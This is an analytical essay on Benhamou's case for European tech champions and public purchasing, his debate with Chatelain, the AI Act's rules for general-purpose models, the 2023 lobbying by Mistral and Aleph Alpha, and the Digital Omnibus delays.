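He wants a Buy European Act, under which public bodies would favour European suppliers. He did not say what would count as European, so it is unclear whether a French cloud provider that runs American software would qualify. He also wants to reserve a share of public contracts for small firms, on the model of the American Small Business Act of 1953. He thought small firms received 27% of American federal purchasing, which is about right, as the official share has been between 26% and 29% in recent years. He called the measure almost free, but a public body pays more when it has to pass over a cheaper offer.

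His third proposal, looser merger control, is meant to produce European companies of international size. He said only four of the world's fifty largest technology companies are European. The fourth proposal is joint borrowing by the 27 member states to invest in technology. He contrasted Draghi's figure of €800 billion a year with the EU's single €750 billion recovery plan after the pandemic. The comparison is misleading because Draghi's figure is the total extra investment Europe needs, much of it private, and covers energy and defence as well as technology.

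Benhamou would concentrate the money on a few sectors, such as health, energy, finance and transport. He recalled that France once tried to support 34 industries, which he said amounted to choosing none.

He also gave examples of the French state buying American technology while it talked about sovereignty. It stored health data with Microsoft, its domestic intelligence service used software from the American company Palantir, and its education ministry renewed its Microsoft contracts. When he told a minister's advisers that the government's record was mixed, one of them corrected him and called it "schizophrenic". These examples support his case that purchasing matters, but if governments lack the will to fine American companies, they may also lack the will to stop buying from them.

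Washington has begun to oppose this remedy too. In November 2026, Rubio warned diplomats that French cloud certification and a draft EU law could bar American firms from some government contracts (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms’ Access*). A Buy European Act would go further than either measure.

Some campaign groups share his alarm but would start with different measures. In AlgorithmWatch's *NGO Letter to von der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty*, they ask the Commission president to press ahead with the open cases and consider using the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows trade measures against a country that uses economic pressure to change European policy. Europe could do both now, while new European companies would take years to grow.

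### Chatelain's objections

Chatelain agreed with Benhamou that the market would not correct itself, but she doubted that large European companies were the answer. Her first objection was that American companies in Europe are already subject to European law. If Europe fails to enforce the law against them, a head office in Paris or Berlin will not by itself improve enforcement.

Her second point was that European giants would behave in the same way. She said Google and Microsoft earn their money by making users dependent and exploiting their data. A European rival would need similar investment, and its investors would expect similar returns, so it would probably copy the model. As an example, she said the state had no hold over the oil company Total while prices soared, even though Total is French. Another deputy, Nicolas Bonnet, suggested building on open-source software, whose code anyone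 can inspect and adapt, instead of copying the American giants. Benhamou saw no conflict between the two approaches, since Google had built Android on open-source software.

He conceded much of the second objection. He said European giants would probably bring the same problems of monopoly and tax avoidance, but they would not be backed by a powerful foreign government that wants to weaken Europe, so Europe could contain them. He saw no way to contain American and Chinese companies except a ban or a forced separation.

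The reply partly answers the first objection by explaining why the same law might be easier to enforce against a European company. No foreign government would respond to a fine with tariffs or visa bans, and none could use sanctions to shut off the company's services. The argument is strongest for cloud services and operating systems, which governments depend on. But Meta's changes to its advertising show that Europe can influence an American company without a ban or a forced separation.

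It does not meet the second. Total has no hostile government behind it either, yet Chatelain complained that France could not control it. A European giant would also have its own government to protect it. By Benhamou's account, Ireland shields foreign companies because it needs their taxes and jobs, and France or Germany would have even more reason to shield their own. He proposed no safeguard against this, such as conditions on public contracts or limits on what a subsidised company may do with its users' data. His plan would make Europe less dependent on the United States, but users could still face the same lock-in and advertising from a European company.

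## The AI Act and the fight over rules for foundation models

Benhamou has said much less in public about the AI Act than about platforms. At the 2026 hearing, he cited only one of its provisions, the ban on social scoring. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he saw the ban as part of a European "third way", distinct from both an "illiberal" American regime and Chinese surveillance.

The ban is narrower than he made it sound. It forbids scoring people on their behaviour or character if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. Banks may still use AI to rate borrowers, although the Act classes this as high-risk.

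In the 2025 debate, Benhamou called alignment the real problem. AI researchers mostly use the word to mean getting a system to do what its developers or users intend. Benhamou used it politically, to mean that AI should fit the principles and values of the society using it, and said that European values differ from American and Chinese ones. He thought the training data mattered less than what a company chooses to do with it, so Europe needs model makers large and financially independent enough to make those choices. The AI Act doesn't require a model to reflect European values. Chatelain pointed out in 2026 that Europeans can attack those values from within, in which case European ownership doesn't guarantee that a model will reflect them.

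Benhamou told her committee that if Europeans rely heavily on foreign tools, they can no longer claim any ethical protection. This is legally wrong, because the Act covers models sold in Europe wherever a company trained them. In practice, a regulator in Brussels can fine an American developer but has little influence over how it builds its next model. Europeans' access to American models is also uncertain. In June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to deny foreigners its newest models, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's Anthropic Crackdown Sets Off AI Alarms for US Allies*.

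Benhamou said that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had clashed with his former employer by refusing to let his tools be used for mass surveillance or the design of autonomous weapons. Amodei's former employer is OpenAI, but the clash was with the US Defense Department. The example complicates Benhamou's argument because an American company had insisted on limits that many Europeans would want.

In 2025, the deputy Philippe Latombe asked Benhamou whether Europe should promote open-source AI when it works out the details of the AI Act. Benhamou called open source strategic, especially for the public sector, but said that the most advanced systems, which could help people create weapons, would need controls other than traditional licences. He did not say which controls. A licence only sets conditions of use, which someone building a weapon will ignore, and once a developer has published a model's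 weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies. The Act exempts all but the most powerful open-source models from some of the paperwork.

He also wanted the same "qualified transparency" for AI systems as for recommendation algorithms. The Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It gives no such role to members of parliament, whom he wanted to involve.

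### The 2025 report

The report that his institute published with Cavada's in 2025 is broader. *A strategic report for democratic, transparent, and sovereign governance of artificial intelligence*, a summary by BeTomorrow, a company that contributed to the report, lists dangers including algorithmic surveillance, violations of social rights and threats to cultural creation. The recommendations concern regulation, training, responsible innovation and public governance. The headline of Szczepanski's *The transparency of AI algorithms could soon become an imperative* (2025) comes from Benhamou and Cavada, who thought democratic societies might soon have to insist on such transparency.

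Benhamou told the deputies that one concern is work, because many companies now use AI instead of hiring interns or junior staff. Another is elections. He said that for $400 a month a bot can now run a whole influence campaign, answering people on social networks without human help, while a Russian troll farm used to cost hundreds of thousands or even millions.

A low price doesn't show that such campaigns change votes. In 2026 Benhamou added that a study in *Nature* had found language models four times as effective at changing opinions as a traditional political campaign. The study compared chatbots with political advertisements, and its participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, unlike voters who come across a bot on social media.

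There is little record of Benhamou commenting on the 2023 lobbying against the foundation-model rules. He did not raise it in either parliamentary appearance, and when he spoke of "ferocious" lobbying in 2026, he meant lobbying by American companies in general. There is no evidence that he took a side in the dispute, although it concerned binding rules and European companies, both of which he cares about.

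### The 2023 negotiations

The Commission's April 2021 proposal set duties according to how people use an AI system, and did not mention foundation models. In June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted to put duties on the companies that make the models. These companies would have to reduce risks, give customers usable documentation, and have independent experts test their models before release and regularly afterwards.

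France, Germany and Italy resisted. In a joint paper in November 2023, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish technical descriptions of their models and at first face no sanctions. The three governments wanted the binding rules to cover applications.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, attributes this position largely to two start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a government retreat. In its lobbying papers, the company argued for regulating applications but not models, and the German government adopted that point. Mistral had only 22 employees, but it met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after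 it was founded. Its representatives also dined with President Macron. Another guest, the founder of the start-up Dust, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the president announce a measure based on it the next.

Mistral's most useful contact was Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of his 2026 hearing, he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. As a minister, he had said that Europe needed more regulation, even if its rules then differed from those of the United States. In 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the AI Act would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government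 colleagues, and Corporate Europe Observatory sees a conflict of interest in his role.

American companies lobbied as well. Corporate Europe Observatory calculates that business interests accounted for 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023. An earlier count in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* put the share for that year at 86%. Both figures measure access to officials, not influence over them. The evidence of influence is stronger for Aleph Alpha because it links a specific demand to the German government's position, though ministers may already have favoured that position.

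In February 2024, two months after negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the law. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front. Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules, so the overlap doesn't prove that it was a front, but it weakens the claim that lighter rules would keep European AI independent of American companies.

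### The compromise and the duties

Negotiators settled the text in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the outcome a victory for the largest AI developers because it left out most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights. Those checks were the part of the draft closest to what Benhamou calls alignment. But the three governments did not get the voluntary system they had asked for either.

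| Issue | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding duties | Codes of conduct | Binding duties, with a code of practice as one way to comply |
| Documentation | All foundation models | Technical descriptions under the codes | All general-purpose models, with partial exemptions for open source |
| Risk assessment and testing | All foundation models | No binding duty | Only models with "systemic risk" |
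| Sanctions | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Every maker of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Unless the open-source exemption applies, it must also keep technical documentation and give information about the model to the companies that build on it.

The stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, those whose capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when a company has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations) to train a model. A common way to estimate this total is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens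 needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the data raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the stricter duties apply.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because many businesses use it. Makers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack.

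Corporate Europe Observatory objected in March 2024 that only one model, OpenAI's GPT-4, reached the threshold. Developers kept using more computing power, and by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models of that scale. The compromise now covers the leading developers.

### Should the rules fall on models or on uses?

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued against regulating models in a November 2023 statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He called a foundation model an engine with no use of its own and compared it to the programming language C. Governments ban malicious software written in C but not the language itself, he said, and nothing in the behaviour of language models justified treating them differently.

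The comparison fails in one important respect. Unlike a programming language, which does only what a programmer writes in it, a model acquires abilities and faults in training that the companies using it did not choose and often cannot see. Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023), writing with eleven other specialists in the open letter *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, therefore argued that regulating only uses would leave European manufacturers and small firms responsible for the failures of models that others had built. A hospital supplier, for example, can test how its product answers patients but can't find out what went into the underlying model.

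Mensch also argues, in Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*, that regulation favours the big players because they can absorb its fixed costs, and he names the AI Act among his examples. If compliance cost every model maker €2 million a year, that would be 10% of turnover for a start-up with €20 million in revenue and 0.002% for a company with €100 billion. This difference is a good reason to keep the basic duties light. It is a weaker objection to the systemic-risk duties, since training a model with 10²⁵ operations already costs tens of millions of euros in computing.

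Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final text was "perfectly manageable". In March 2025 he still thought the Act focused too much on technology but was "in a workable state", and he saw bigger problems elsewhere (Bertuzzi, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*, 2025). Four months later Mistral joined more than 45 business leaders in asking the Commission for a two-year pause (Sifted, *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act*, 2025). Later that month it signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

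### The champions argument

Much of what Mistral AI asks for in its policy paper resembles Benhamou's positions: demand for home-grown AI, protection of strategic sectors and support for European companies. Mensch also complains that Europe has around 60 telecoms operators and the United States three, a complaint similar to Benhamou's case for looser merger control. Many politicians also have hopes for Mistral. At the company's hearing in May 2026, the chair, Isabelle Rauch, told it that much hope rested on it, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026).

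In 2023 France and Germany used this shared aim as a reason to weaken the rules. Benhamou says regulation won't work without European companies, and Mistral's side said such companies would fail under the regulation. A government that accepts both claims will tend to build the companies first and postpone the rules. Benhamou told the committee that regulation meant to develop Europe's own industry would be "offensive", while regulation that only limited the harm from American companies would achieve nothing in the long run. A lobbyist for Mistral could quote that against almost any obligation that burdens a European start-up.

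Bengio and colleagues argued that compliance would mark European model makers as trustworthy and so give them a competitive advantage. Benhamou made a similar point about data protection in 2019, so he may well agree, but he has not applied the point to foundation models. The advantage is also uncertain, because American model makers that comply can claim the same mark of trust.

Benhamou is more suspicious of Mistral's funding than of its lobbying. In 2025 he warned that American investors could at any time force a company they had largely financed to move to the United States. At the 2026 hearing he named Mistral, saying that American capital had financed it, with all the risks of relocation this implied, through a shareholders' agreement "of which we know nothing".

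He therefore could not say whether the shareholders' agreement gives anyone the power to move Mistral, which investors do not get merely by holding shares. His description also left out the largest shareholder, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 for about 11% of the company. His worry would be easier to settle if France supported such companies only after seeing their shareholders' agreements, though he did not propose this.

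### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to fine these companies since 2 August 2026. Four months is too short to judge whether it will act as slowly as it did under the DSA, when it issued its first fine more than two years after the largest platforms had to comply.

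The Digital Omnibus left these model rules in place but postponed the rules on high-risk uses. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the rules for uses such as recruitment and credit will apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. Companies thus got a good part of the pause they had asked for. Europe now enforces its rules on models while many of its rules on uses are delayed, even though Mistral and its allies argued in 2023 that the law should regulate uses instead of models.

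Benhamou has made no clear statement on the amendment. He did not mention it when he testified in April 2026, while negotiators were still working on it. Atlantico's *IA : après les restrictions de modèles, les autorisations* (2026), a June article with him, opens with his usual argument for industrial champions.

The delay affects one of Benhamou's main concerns, AI systems designed to influence how people vote. The AI Act classes these systems as high-risk, so the duties for them will start in December 2027, eight months after the French presidential election. These duties would not stop a foreign agency that runs bots in secret, but without the delay they would have applied to companies that openly sell such tools in Europe.
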